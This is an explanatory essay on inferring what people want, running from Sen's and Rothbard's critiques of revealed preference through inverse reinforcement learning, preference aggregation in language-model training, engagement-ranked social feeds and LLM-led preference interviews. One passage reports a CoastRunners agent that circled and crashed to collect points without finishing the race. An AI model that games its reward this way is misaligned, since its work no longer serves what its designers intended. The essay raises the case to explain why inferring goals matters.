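Amartya Sen (1973), in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, objected that choice and preference are different things. *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* explains that part of his argument concerns the word "reveals". To say that behaviour reveals a preference assumes that there is a preference inside the person, which the behaviour may or may not reveal. People may act strategically, and some even want to hide their preferences. If Ana volunteers for night shifts so that her manager will consider her for promotion, her choice is deliberate and perhaps consistent, but it would be a mistake to conclude that she likes working nights.

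One reply, which Gul and Pesendorfer defend, is that "preference" in economics is just a summary of choices. This avoids the objection but gives up Samuelson's original goal. If "she prefers *x*" means only that she picks *x* when *y* is available, it doesn't follow that *x* leaves her better off. An allocator meant to give people what suits them must also assume that people choose what they think is best for them, all things considered. This assumption about their minds is often reasonable.

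In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) went further and argued that nobody can judge whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's aims, values or norms. A guest who politely avoids the largest apple on offer looks inconsistent to an observer who doesn't know that this is good manners. The shopper who contradicted herself on Tuesday may also have been buying for a neighbour. The axioms are mathematically sound, but before applying them, somebody has to decide that the two days' purchases express the same person's wants in the same circumstances.

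### Rothbard's demonstrated preference

The shopper might also have changed her mind overnight. This possibility is central to the work of Murray Rothbard, a follower of Ludwig von Mises in the Austrian school of economics. The school tries to deduce economics from the fact that people act on purpose. In *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* (1956), Rothbard held that a real choice demonstrates a preference, but only at the moment of choosing. If a man spends an hour at a concert when he could have gone to a film, he preferred the concert then. If he spends five dollars on a shirt, he preferred the shirt to anything else he could have done with the money.

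This resembles Samuelson's idea, but Rothbard thought Samuelson had made an unstated assumption. To combine Monday's purchase with Tuesday's, an economist must assume that the shopper has the same ranking on both days. Rothbard distinguished this *constancy* from *consistency*, which only requires that a person's ranking at any one time doesn't run in a circle. He saw nothing irrational about changing one's mind. On his view, the shopper preferred (1,2) on Monday and (2,1) on Tuesday, so the two choices don't contradict each other.

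He is right that the axioms test constancy and consistency together, so a violation doesn't show which of them failed. But if an action shows a preference only for the moment of that action, as he proposes, then Ana's manager can learn nothing from her two shift swaps about what she will want on next month's roster. An allocator always acts after it has gathered its evidence, so it has to assume that people's tastes last for a while. A sensible allocator would treat that assumption as a guess and check it.

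Rothbard criticized questionnaires even more harshly, calling it absurd to try to learn people's tastes by quizzing them. He argued that this method also assumes that tastes stay constant, that people value things differently when they talk about them than when they have to choose, and that they may lie. He credited Samuelson with rejecting questionnaires too.

His principle also excludes indifference and measurable strength of preference, because an act shows only that someone ranked one thing above another. He did allow sums of money into the ranking, as in his example of a buyer who values a Rembrandt at $10,000, a Holbein at $8,000 and a painting by Munnings at $20. Thousands of sums rank between the Holbein and the Munnings, and relatively few between the Rembrandt and the Holbein. An allocator could use this as a rough guide to strength, but it would be comparing different people's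 preferences in dollars, and a dollar usually matters more to a poor person than to a rich one.

### From single choices to the free market

Rothbard used demonstrated preference to argue for a market without government. He held that economists may say "social utility" has increased only if at least one person gains and nobody loses. When two people trade voluntarily, both show that they expect to gain. He concluded that the free market, which is the sum of such trades, always increases social utility.

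Rothbard argued that an envious man who hates to see others prosper demonstrates no loss through his actions, and that his complaints might be a joke or a lie. But when the state forbids a trade, the would-be traders lose while the officials who impose the ban gain, and economists have no way to weigh the loss against the gain. Taxes also force people to pay for things they wouldn't have bought, and every government activity depends on taxes. Rothbard therefore concluded that no act of government can increase social utility.

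Rothbard's argument treats losses unequally. As Caplan points out, if there is no proof that the envious man objects to other people's trades, there is also no proof that he doesn't. Under Rothbard's own rule, an economist should therefore remain agnostic about whether a trade increases social utility. Rothbard also can't call the government's ban inefficient, because he can't weigh the officials' gain against the traders' loss.

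The word "voluntarily" raises a further difficulty. Megger considers a robber's victim who hands over his money to stay alive. If every act demonstrates a preference, so does this one. To exclude such cases, Rothbard's followers usually count an act as voluntary only if nobody has violated the actor's property rights. Megger also describes someone who borrows a bicycle and then threatens to destroy it unless the owner pays $10. Whether the owner pays voluntarily depends on whether we consider ownership of the bicycle or physical control of it. Rothbard's conclusion therefore seems to need a theory of just ownership, although he said he had reached it without any ethical judgement.

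### Do unchosen preferences count?

The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1977 that Austrian economics needs preferences that nobody demonstrates. According to the Austrians' own law of diminishing marginal utility, each additional unit of a good is worth less to a person than the one before. But two eggs count as units of the same good only if she regards them as interchangeable, which means being indifferent between them. Megger also recounts Nozick's argument about cost. The cost of going to a concert is the best alternative a person gives up. If she turns down both a film and a dinner, her choice shows that she preferred the concert, but not which of the other two she ranked second. An economist who speaks of the concert's cost has to assume that she ranked them.

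Austrian economists have answered the point about eggs in several ways. Walter Block, in *Response to Wysocki on indifference*, defends his earlier view that units can be alike until somebody chooses between them. *Rejoinder to Block on indifference* summarises Hans-Hermann Hoppe's position that two things are separate alternatives only if the person prefers one to the other. If she doesn't care which egg she takes, she is choosing an egg over no egg. Hoppe's answer seems better, but it means we need to know how she saw her options before we can say what she chose, and we can't learn that by watching her take an egg. *A Note on Nozick's Problem* (2011), from an Austrian economics journal, concedes that economists can't define a stock of a good without referring to indifference.

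Caplan's simpler argument is that he knows by introspection that he wants ice cream right now, even though "now" would be over before he could find a seller. Block replied that such a wish isn't a preference in the technical sense, which covers only the rankings on which people act. In the Mises Institute's *Misunderstanding Demonstrated Preference*, David Gordon similarly says that the doctrine concerns only the options that a person faces at a given time. His example is a prude who is unhappy that other people use pornography but has no practical way to stop them. Gordon agrees that the prude in one sense prefers a world without pornography, but says that this sense isn't relevant to Austrian economics.

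That makes the doctrine easier to defend, but it weakens Rothbard's conclusion about markets. An economist may choose to study only the preferences people act on, but she can't then conclude that a trade harms nobody, because people like the prude may lose by it even if she doesn't study their losses. Megger considers five readings of the doctrine and finds only one free of serious objections, namely that only the preferences people act on affect the economy. This is true of prices, for example, because somebody who wants a house but never bids for one doesn't push up house prices. It doesn't follow that an allocator should ignore what that person wants.

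### Is an answer an action?

Answering a question is itself an action, although Rothbard contrasted asking people with watching them act. Caplan jokes that somebody who signs a contract may have demonstrated only a preference for writing her name on a piece of paper. We know she has done more than that because she knows her signature commits her to something.

*Subjectivity and Demonstrated Preference*, an article on the Mises Institute site Power & Market, describes a hypothetical bidder in an online auction who says he would pay $40 at most and then wins with a bid of $45. The article treats this as a case of actions overriding words, but the bidder stated a number both times, and only the $45 could cost him money. The important distinction therefore seems to be whether an answer has consequences for the person giving it. Rothbard's objection to idle questionnaires doesn't apply to a form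 that decides which shifts Ana will work. Economists can also test answers for consistency much as they test purchases, and *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (2024) applies a version of Afriat's theorem to survey design.

However, when a person's answer has consequences, it shows which expected consequences she prefers, and this may differ from the preference she states. Suppose each worker names one shift. The manager gives each shift to someone who named it, drawing lots if several people did, and assigns the remaining shifts at random. Ana expects Ben and Cleo to name mornings. If she does the same, she has a one-in-three chance of each shift, which is worth 0.63 to her. If she names evenings, she is certain to get them, which is worth 0.9. So she names evenings, although she prefers mornings.

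Ana's answer is a real action, and it demonstrates that she would rather have a sure evening than a lottery over all three shifts. A manager who concludes that she likes evenings best has misread it. To interpret it correctly, he has to consider his own rule and what Ana believed about her colleagues, or else use a strategy-proof rule, under which nobody can gain by misreporting. Rothbard's point about time applies even then, because Ana's form shows what she wanted on the day she filled it in. If her children change schools in March, the manager will need to ask her again.

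## Can an AI system infer what people value from how they behave?

Samuelson and his successors worked with purchases at known prices. Computer scientists study a broader version of the problem, called inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers what someone is trying to achieve from how she drives, tidies a room or swaps shifts. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which gives a number to everything that can happen, and a program learns to collect the most reward. In the inverse problem, the program is given the behaviour and has to find the reward function.

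One reason to infer goals from behaviour is that people often write bad reward functions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, mention a program trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It didn't finish the course, because a bug let it score more points by crashing round in circles. A program that learned the goal from good players might avoid this kind of mistake.

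### From behaviour to a reward function

Skalse and Abate (2024) describe the general method in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A program starts with a record of what somebody does in each situation, such as which shift Ana takes from each roster. The programmer then assumes a behavioural model, a rule connecting what people want to what they do. The program looks for a reward function that would have produced Ana's behaviour if she followed that rule.

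The simplest rule is that people always do what is best for them. But suppose Ana chooses between a morning and an evening shift 100 times, and takes the morning 73 times and the evening 27 times. If her tastes are constant and she never makes mistakes, she can't strictly prefer either one. Many programs therefore assume that people choose noisily, picking better options more often but not always:

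P(*a*) = exp(β*u*(*a*)) / Σ exp(β*u*(*b*)), or P(*a*) ∝ exp(β*u*(*a*)).

Here *u*(*a*) is the utility of option *a*, and the sum runs over all the options. The number β measures how consistently the person picks the options she prefers. If β is 0, she picks at random, and if it is very large, she almost always picks the option she likes most.

With two options, the formula implies that the ratio of the probabilities is exp(β × the difference in utility). Ana's ratio is 73/27, or about 2.7, which is close to exp(1). So

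β × (*u*(morning) − *u*(evening)) ≈ 1.

We can't learn anything else from the split. Ana may have a β of 1 and prefer mornings by 1 unit, which means she has a strong preference but is often distracted. Or she may have a β of 10 and prefer them by 0.1, which means she has a mild preference but chooses carefully. With a thousand more choices, we could estimate the 73% more precisely, but we still couldn't distinguish how consistently she chooses from how strong her preference is.

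A wrong β often does no harm when only one person is involved. Skalse and Abate prove that a program with the wrong β will still rank a person's options correctly if the rest of its model is right. The program can also still infer the relative strengths of the person's preferences. If Ana takes evenings over nights 95 times in 100, the ratio is 19, which is about exp(3), so the gap between evening and night is about three times the gap between morning and evening. If nights score 0 and mornings 1, evenings score about 0.75, and the program can work this out without asking her about gambles. But this assumes that she is equally consistent in both comparisons.

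An allocator serving several people does need to know β. If Ana and Ben both choose one option over another 73% of the time, one of them may care ten times as much about the difference but choose ten times as carelessly. The noisy-choice formula is no better than the standard gamble at putting different people's preferences on a common scale.

Mistakes can also be useful to an observer. If Ana can always choose among all three shifts and never makes a mistake, she'll always take mornings, and nobody will learn whether she prefers evenings or nights. If she sometimes makes mistakes, and picks evenings more often than nights, an observer can infer that evenings are her second choice. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that perfect behaviour shows which courses of action are best but, outside trivial cases, usually not how the others rank. Given enough data, an observer can infer the full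 ranking from behaviour that follows the noisy-choice formula.

### When circumstances change

That guarantee applies only to the environment in which the program observed the person. Suppose Ana takes a bus that is late half the time, although she could walk. Perhaps lateness doesn't bother her and every ride is worth 5 to her, or perhaps a punctual ride is worth 10 and a late one 0. Both explanations give the bus an average value of 5, so if walking is worth 4, both predict that she'll usually take the bus. Then the timetable changes, and the bus is late nine times out of ten. She'll keep taking it if lateness doesn't bother her, but if it does, the bus is now worth only 1 on average and she'll tend to walk.

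Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions that explain behaviour equally well in one environment can disagree as much as possible in another, even if the two environments differ only slightly. They also find that small errors in the programmer's assumptions about how the world works, or about how much people discount the future, can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. For instance, someone who takes double shifts and is exhausted the following week may not mind exhaustion, or may give little thought to the future.

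These are worst cases, and the proofs don't establish how often they occur. Observing people in several environments can also reduce the ambiguity. If the program had data on Ana's journeys from before and after the timetable changed, it could have told the two explanations apart. But an allocator is particularly prone to this problem, because a new roster or kind of shift changes the environment in which it learned people's preferences.

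### Loving mornings or failing to avoid them

So far we have assumed that Ana is trying to get what she wants and usually succeeds. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what an observer could learn without that assumption. They model a person as a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns any reward function into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases. The observer sees only the behaviour, *p*(*R*).

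Now define an opposite planner, −*p*, which does with any reward function what *p* would do with its negative, so that −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). It follows that

−*p*(−*R*) = *p*(−(−*R*)) = *p*(*R*).

A rational Ana who loves mornings behaves exactly like an anti-rational Ana who hates mornings and always picks what she hates. Her behavior is equally consistent with wanting nothing and acting purely by reflex, or with wanting to do exactly what she does at every moment, including spilling her coffee.

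When several theories fit the data, scientists usually choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function. Reversing both takes only a few extra instructions, so the explanation that Ana is anti-rational is about as simple as the explanation that she is rational. The reflex explanation is among the simplest because it needs little more than a description of her behaviour.

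The explanation that most people would accept is probably more complicated, because it has to specify which of Ana's actions were mistakes and how large each mistake was, including exactly how much an irrelevant number changes the price she would pay for a keyboard. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but don't claim to prove it. Even if they are wrong, the reversal shows that simplicity can't distinguish what Ana wants from its opposite.

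More observation wouldn't help, because the result already assumes that the observer knows what Ana would do in every situation. Asking her doesn't solve the problem by itself either, because answering is also behaviour, and the anti-rational Ana would say that she loves mornings. The observer needs an assumption about what people want or how rational they are, such as that people usually mean what they say. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, and it can't come from observation alone.

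Nobody seriously believes that Ana is anti-rational. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge one another's wants and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share some normative assumptions. The result is therefore no reason to give up on inference, but it does show that a program can predict behaviour perfectly and still be wrong about what people want. In practice, inference is hardest where people's judgements differ. For example, someone who opens an app eighty times a day may love it or may be unable to leave it alone, and two sensible observers could disagree about which.

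### Better models, more evidence and questions

One way to improve these inferences is to make more realistic assumptions about human error. A program that models mistakes only as random will treat a repeated mistake as evidence of a preference. In 2015, Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman built programs that infer a person's preferences together with particular biases, such as short-sighted planning. Skalse and Abate describe a later study by Chan and colleagues, which found that inaccurate models of behaviour can cause large errors, which shrink as the models improve. Skalse and Abate doubt that any model will ever be completely right.

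A program can also combine different kinds of evidence. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose treating nearly everything people do to guide a machine as a noisy choice. The programmer has to specify what else the person could have done and what each option would mean for the machine's behaviour. Someone who switches off a robot could have let it carry on, so she presumably prefers that it stop rather than do whatever it was about to do. Someone who pushes its arm aside could have pushed it differently or not at all.

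Statements can be treated as choices because the speaker could have said something else. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could obey by standing still, but a speaker who wanted that would probably have said so. The instruction therefore suggests that the speaker wants the robot to do its job on dry land. Even the state of a room can be evidence of what people want. A spotless carpet beside a well-used path suggests that people have been avoiding the carpet.

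Because every kind of evidence goes into the same formula, a program can multiply the results. Suppose it starts by assigning equal probability to Ana preferring mornings by 1 unit and to her preferring evenings by 1 unit. If β is 1 for her choices and she takes one morning shift, the odds become exp(1), or about 2.7 to 1, in favour of mornings. If she then says that she prefers mornings, and β is 2 for her statements, the odds rise to exp(3), or about 20 to 1.

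The formula treats what people say and what they choose as the same kind of evidence, but someone still has to decide how reliable each one is. If the smart pantry's owner says she wants healthier food, the programmer might trust her enough to count this as odds of 20 to 1, and give each snack choice a β of only 0.1, so that eating Doritos once counts for almost nothing. After fifty bags, the choices count as odds of exp(5), or about 148 to 1, and outweigh what she said. Multiplying the odds this way assumes that each choice is separate evidence, but a habit may be one mistake repeated fifty times.

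The programmer may also be wrong about what the options were. If Ana took an evening shift because her manager had already promised the morning to Ben, a program that assumes she could have had the morning will draw the wrong conclusion. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge this risk, which is greatest when the program has to guess the options. When a person compares two options that the program displays, it doesn't have to guess. But in Jeon and colleagues' experiments, the program learned most from demonstrations at first, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning.

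A machine can also treat a person's values as uncertain and ask about them. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues proposed this approach in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and researchers now often call such set-ups assistance games. The person and the machine both try to maximise the person's reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The machine therefore benefits from watching her, asking questions and accepting corrections.

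Suppose the right shift for Ana is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, and the machine estimates a 60% chance that she wants mornings. Assigning her a morning now has an expected value of 0.6. If she answers questions correctly nine times in ten, and the annoyance of answering subtracts 0.05, asking first has an expected value of 0.85, so the machine should ask. But if the estimate is already 95%, mornings would still be more likely even if she answered "evenings", so asking would annoy her without changing her shift.

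That is sensible if the 95% is justified. If it came from a bad model of how Ana chooses, the machine will confidently do the wrong thing and won't ask her first. Assistance games give a machine a reason to ask, but they still depend on good assumptions about people. The basic version includes only one person, so it doesn't settle whose preference should prevail when Ana and Ben both want the morning.

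### The comparisons that train language models

Training language models on human comparisons involves both elicitation and inference. A rater who says which of two answers is better is stating a preference, since she usually doesn't have to rely on the answer she picks. The developer then infers how good each answer is, typically with the noisy-choice formula for two options. Raters report only which answer is better, so the estimate of how much better depends on an assumption about how they make mistakes.

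Pooling people's comparisons adds another ambiguity. If 73% of comparisons favour answer A over answer B, every rater may lean slightly towards A, or 73% of raters may always prefer A while the rest always prefer B. A single formula for everyone gives the same scores in both cases, because it treats disagreement between people like one person's inconsistency.

*Aggregation* explains what happens when raters disagree in direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on comparisons without a separate scoring model. Under some assumptions, the trained model favours answers with high Borda scores. In a Borda count, an answer earns a point each time a rater ranks it above another answer. Suppose 60 raters rank three answers A, B, C, while 40 rank them B, C, A. A gets 120 points, B gets 140 and C gets 40. B wins, although most raters prefer A to B. If C weren't among the answers,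 A would win. The result depends on which answers the developer includes, and the model's preferences can diverge from the Borda ranking if the developer samples some kinds of answers more often than others.

### When a feed learns from its users

Social media companies have long ranked posts mainly by inferring what users want from their behaviour. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares this to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may be hoping somebody will take the bowl away.

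Their model splits a user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each post, the impulsive self carries her on to the next one with probability *p*, whatever her reflective self wants. They call *p* the content's moreishness. With probability *q*, the reflective self still has something to gain from continuing. While it does, each post is worth *v* on average. Once it has nothing more to gain, further posts are worth nothing. In both cases, the time each post takes would have been worth *W* elsewhere.

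She therefore spends an average of 1/(1 − *q*) posts enjoying herself and another *p*/(1 − *p*) unable to stop. If she visits at all,

average session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

average net value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

With *v* = 2 and *W* = 1, the formulas give these results:

| Content | *q* | *p* | Posts per session | Net value to user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
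| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| As moreish as she will accept | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

A company can double a user's average session from 5 posts to 10 by making its content interesting for longer, which also doubles the value she gets. It can get the same increase by making the content more moreish (harder to stop consuming), which leaves her with no value. If the company makes the posts slightly more moreish still, she will stop visiting altogether, so engagement will rise steadily and then collapse.

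Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company wants only to make users happy, so the mistake comes from its inference rather than greed. Engagement can still be informative in their model, because some content is both more enjoyable and harder to stop consuming, and up to a point engagement and value rise together. The model also makes what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, because it treats what the user's reflective self wants as the user's real preferences. Many people would agree with that assumption, but click data can't show that it is right.

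### What Twitter's ranking gave people

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested how far Twitter's engagement-based feed differed from what users said they wanted. In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets from each person's feed. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then saw the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

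The table shows how the engagement-based feed differed from the chronological one. The unit is the standard deviation, which measures how much scores typically vary.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see tweets like these, all tweets | +0.06 |
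| Wanting to see tweets like these, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed. For political tweets, therefore, how users spent their time conflicted with what they said they wanted. But people liked the algorithm's selection slightly better overall, so the study doesn't show that engagement is always a bad guide to what people want.

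The researchers then built a third feed for each person from the same tweets, choosing the ten she said she wanted most. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement-based one, mostly because it removed tweets from the reader's political opponents and attacks on her own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. A modified version broke ties in favour of tweets without political hostility. It greatly reduced the hostility and did not show people more from their own side.

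Whether the loss of opposing tweets is a fault depends on the feed's purpose. The feed worked if it is meant to give users what they say they want. If it is also meant to expose people to other views, somebody has to add that goal, because users' stated preferences didn't include it. The evidence is also limited, because the researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to rearrange, and the engagement algorithm had picked about half of them. Twitter could have searched a much larger pool and might have found civil tweets from opponents that people wanted to read.

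### Newer trials and feeds that take instructions

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) was larger and much longer. For six months around the 2024 US presidential election, 9,386 people used a browser extension that showed their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds either in the normal order or in one of five alternative rankings, assigned at random. According to the organisers' summary, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the alternatives reduced a prespecified index of polarisation. That suggests companies can pursue other goals without losing engagement. But experts had selected the rankings for their likely social benefits, so the trial didn't test whether users got more of what they wanted.

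Two other projects started from users' own values. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) used a language model to label the values in tweets, then reordered users' feeds by how much weight each user gave those values. It reports that the new feeds were recognisably different from the engagement-based feed. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with unreliable sources. When participants arranged a feed for an imaginary user, it contained more reliable sources than an engagement-based feed, and they found it more satisfying.

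Kim and colleagues excluded people whose behaviour matched what they said, so the study can't show how common a gap between the two is. People building a feed for somebody else may also follow their ideals more than their tastes. Surveys may exaggerate what people think they ought to want, just as clicks may exaggerate what they want on impulse. To find out which feed suits people better, researchers would need to let them use each one for a while and then ask whether they would keep it.

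With language models, people can now describe the feed they want in words. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 400 people to describe a feed they would like on the social network Bluesky. A language model then interviewed some of them, asking about the feed's purpose and suggesting cases they might not have considered, such as how much sarcasm to allow in a humorous feed. Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the feed built after the interview to the one built from their first description, 29% preferred the original and 23% were neutral. People who revised their descriptions on their own, with similar written advice, were split about evenly between their old and new feeds.

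Large companies have started to offer something similar. Instagram began testing topic controls in October 2025 and extended them to its main feed in June 2026. Its head, Adam Mosseri, acknowledged that the system had been learning from what people tapped and watched without letting them say what they wanted (reported in Social Media Today's *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*). By October 2026, according to Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026), Facebook users could describe in their own words what they wanted to see more or less of, and their recommendations would change within the same session.

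Meta combines these instructions with what it infers from likes, comments, viewing and thousands of other signals, so it still decides how much weight to give the instructions relative to behaviour. In Fast Company's *Instagram's new feature finally gives you (a little) more control*, Instagram's head of product described people's chosen topics as one input among others. Meta also decides which requests are possible. When the reporter for Engadget's *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* asked for posts from people she followed, the app found no results.

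*PILOT* (2025) describes a research system that gives users more control over how it interprets them. A language model turns a request into entries in a list of sources, filters and weights, but doesn't rank the posts itself. Users can see the list and change, pause or delete any entry that is wrong.

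## Can people simply tell an AI system what they want?

Facebook users can now describe the posts they would like to see, and workers could describe the shifts they want in the same way. Ana might write "mornings if possible, but I'm flexible", and a language model could read her note along with everyone else's before proposing a roster. But her note could mean that she'd happily work evenings, or that she'd put up with two a month.

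Ana could fill the gaps by writing a longer note, or the model could interview her. A program could also calculate which question would yield the most information and ask her that one.

### From a description to an interview

Much current work on interviews starts from *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023). Li and colleagues point out that someone who says she enjoys articles about tennis may follow the professional circuit or want to improve her own serve. She knows which she means, so she may not notice that her description is ambiguous. The researchers therefore had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, ask users questions.

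Their 388 participants each worked on one of three topics: which online articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. Some wrote a short paragraph about their preferences. Others spent up to five minutes with GPT-4, which asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions or invented borderline cases for them to judge. For the articles, two more groups labelled existing examples instead. Everybody then judged new cases, and GPT-4 predicted their answers from their earlier responses.

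The interviews led to better predictions than the written paragraphs in 6 of 10 comparisons, or 7 of 10 on a measure that also rewarded speed. Yes-or-no questions did better than paragraphs on all three topics, although the study was too small to confirm this for the moral topic. People generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing.

For email addresses, predictions based on the paragraphs were slightly worse than predictions made with no information. This may be chance, but some participants had misdescribed their preferences. One wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one that ended in ".edu", presumably because they hadn't thought of universities. An interviewer who brings up a university address can catch the mistake before anyone applies the rule.

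Later work has made the interviews more systematic. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) remove answers one at a time from a complete user profile and train a model to ask the questions that would recover them. *LLMREI* (2025) tested interviews that collect software requirements. The better of two versions drew out 61% of the requirements fully and another 13% partly. Every requirement came up in at least one interview, but on average an interview missed about a quarter of them. A person interviewed only once may therefore leave out things that matter, even if the model asks good follow-up questions.

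### Choosing the next question

Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, have a language model propose several questions, then calculate how much each should reveal. The formula is

expected information = H(answer) − average H(answer, if we knew the preference).

H measures uncertainty in bits. It is 0 for an answer we can predict with certainty and 1 for a fair coin toss. For a yes-or-no question with probability *p* of a yes, H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

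Suppose a program considers four shifts equally likely to be Ana's favourite: a morning, a split shift that gets her home by four, an evening and a night. It also assumes that she answers questions about shifts correctly nine times in ten, so even if it knew her favourite, it would still have 0.47 bits of uncertainty about what she'd say.

| Question | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty if we knew her favourite | Expected information |
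|---|---|---|---|
| Would you like a shift that suits you? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Did you sleep well last night? | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Is the night shift your favourite? | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Do you want to be home by six? | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

Everyone would say yes to the first question. Her answer about sleep is hard to predict, but knowing which shift she wanted would not help the program predict it, so the answer reveals nothing about shifts. The question about six o'clock is the best of the four because it divides the possibilities evenly.

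If Ana says yes, the morning and split shifts rise to a probability of 45% each, and the evening and night shifts fall to 5% each. The program next asks whether she prefers the morning or the split shift, because that question is now worth 0.48 bits, assuming that somebody who wants neither answers at random. Repeating the question she just answered would be worth only 0.21 bits, even if a second slip were independent of the first.

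Choudhury and colleagues tested the method on the guessing game Twenty Questions, where it raised the success rate by an average of 37 percentage points over prompting the model to ask good questions. It also improved film recommendations. Part of the gain came from checking the model's guesses against earlier answers, because even strong models kept making guesses that those answers had ruled out.

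An allocator has to decide how it will use the information. Learning whether Ana hates traffic might reveal a lot about her without helping anyone choose between the available shifts. *VISTA* (2026) therefore scores each question by how much it is expected to reveal about the specific answers the system needs to predict. It stops when the best remaining question scores less than a set fraction of the best score at the start. If that fraction were a quarter, Ana's interview would end once no question was expected to reveal more than 0.13 bits.

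These calculations can only choose among possibilities already included in the program. If Ana wants a four-day week, none of the questions in the table will uncover it, though an open question might. Some newer systems therefore use conversation to find out what matters to a person, then use calculated questions to estimate how much each thing matters.

*Supporting High-Stakes Decision Making Through Interactive Preference Elicitation in the Latent Space* (Eichelbeck, Voigt and Althoff, 2026) applies interactive preference elicitation to renting a home. The user first answers a model's questions about firm limits, such as the highest rent and the longest commute, and about what matters most. The program then refines its estimate of the user's preferences by showing pairs of homes. Having the model assign a numerical weight to each feature directly gave worse results than starting every user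 with the same weights. Accuracy improved by 25% when the model ranked the features instead and the ranking was converted into approximate weights.

*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for investments. Its program keeps 200 weighted guesses about how much an investor cares about risk, fees and so on. Each choice, stated rule or passing remark from the investor shifts the weights. This gave better recommendations early in the conversation than a language model alone, but mixing different kinds of question made the later estimates less stable.

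Both of these systems learned from simulated users, which is a serious weakness because a program that quickly learns what a simulated tenant wants may be much slower with a real one. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared real people with simulations built from their profiles. After reading a person's conversations with four language models, the simulation picked that person's favourite 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time.

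### Thirteen lotteries and a prompt

Ellis and Huang made the most direct comparison of written instructions and choices. Their 267 American participants first chose between 13 pairs of lotteries. They then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. They could still see their earlier choices and spent at least a minute on the page. Finally, they chose between 13 new pairs that resembled the first set. The researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 either a person's earlier choices or their written instructions, and had it predict that person's new choices. One decision, made by the participant or by an agent, determined a real bonus, which gave participants good reason to take care.

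| Basis of the prediction | Correct |
|---|---|
| No personal information | 65% |
| The person's own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from her 13 choices | 73% |
| Her 13 choices | 74% |
| A standard economic model fitted to her 13 choices | 75% |

The economic model assumes that each person has a fixed attitude to risk and makes mistakes according to the noisy-choice formula. Its lead over Claude could be due to chance, so a program doesn't need a language model to learn this much from choices.

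Claude predicted as well from two choices between lotteries as from a prompt when the choices were hard enough to be informative. With two pairs in which one lottery was plainly better, it reached only 68%, because nearly everybody answers those the same way.

The prompts that Claude wrote did about as well as the choices themselves, so most of this information can be put into words, but people didn't manage to do so in their own prompts. Their prompts averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for Claude's, and used words such as "highest" and "chance" where Claude's more often used "expected" and "value".

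Results varied widely around these averages. Predictions based on choices were more accurate for 46% of participants, predictions based on prompts were more accurate for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Choices had the greatest advantage among people who violated the standard theory of choice under risk. For example, someone might prefer a guaranteed prize to an 80% chance of a larger one. If both probabilities are divided by four, the choice is between a 25% chance of the smaller prize and a 20% chance of the larger. Under the theory, she should still choose the smaller prize, but many people switch.

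Ellis and Huang gave each person four opportunities to show inconsistencies of this kind. Among people who showed none, prompts and choices predicted about equally well. Each inconsistency was associated with a drop in accuracy of about 4 percentage points for prompts and under 3 for choices. This is likely because inconsistent people's attitudes are more complicated and therefore harder to describe. Few people would think to write "I like a sure thing, but once nothing is sure I'd rather go for the big prize," even though it describes the pattern well.

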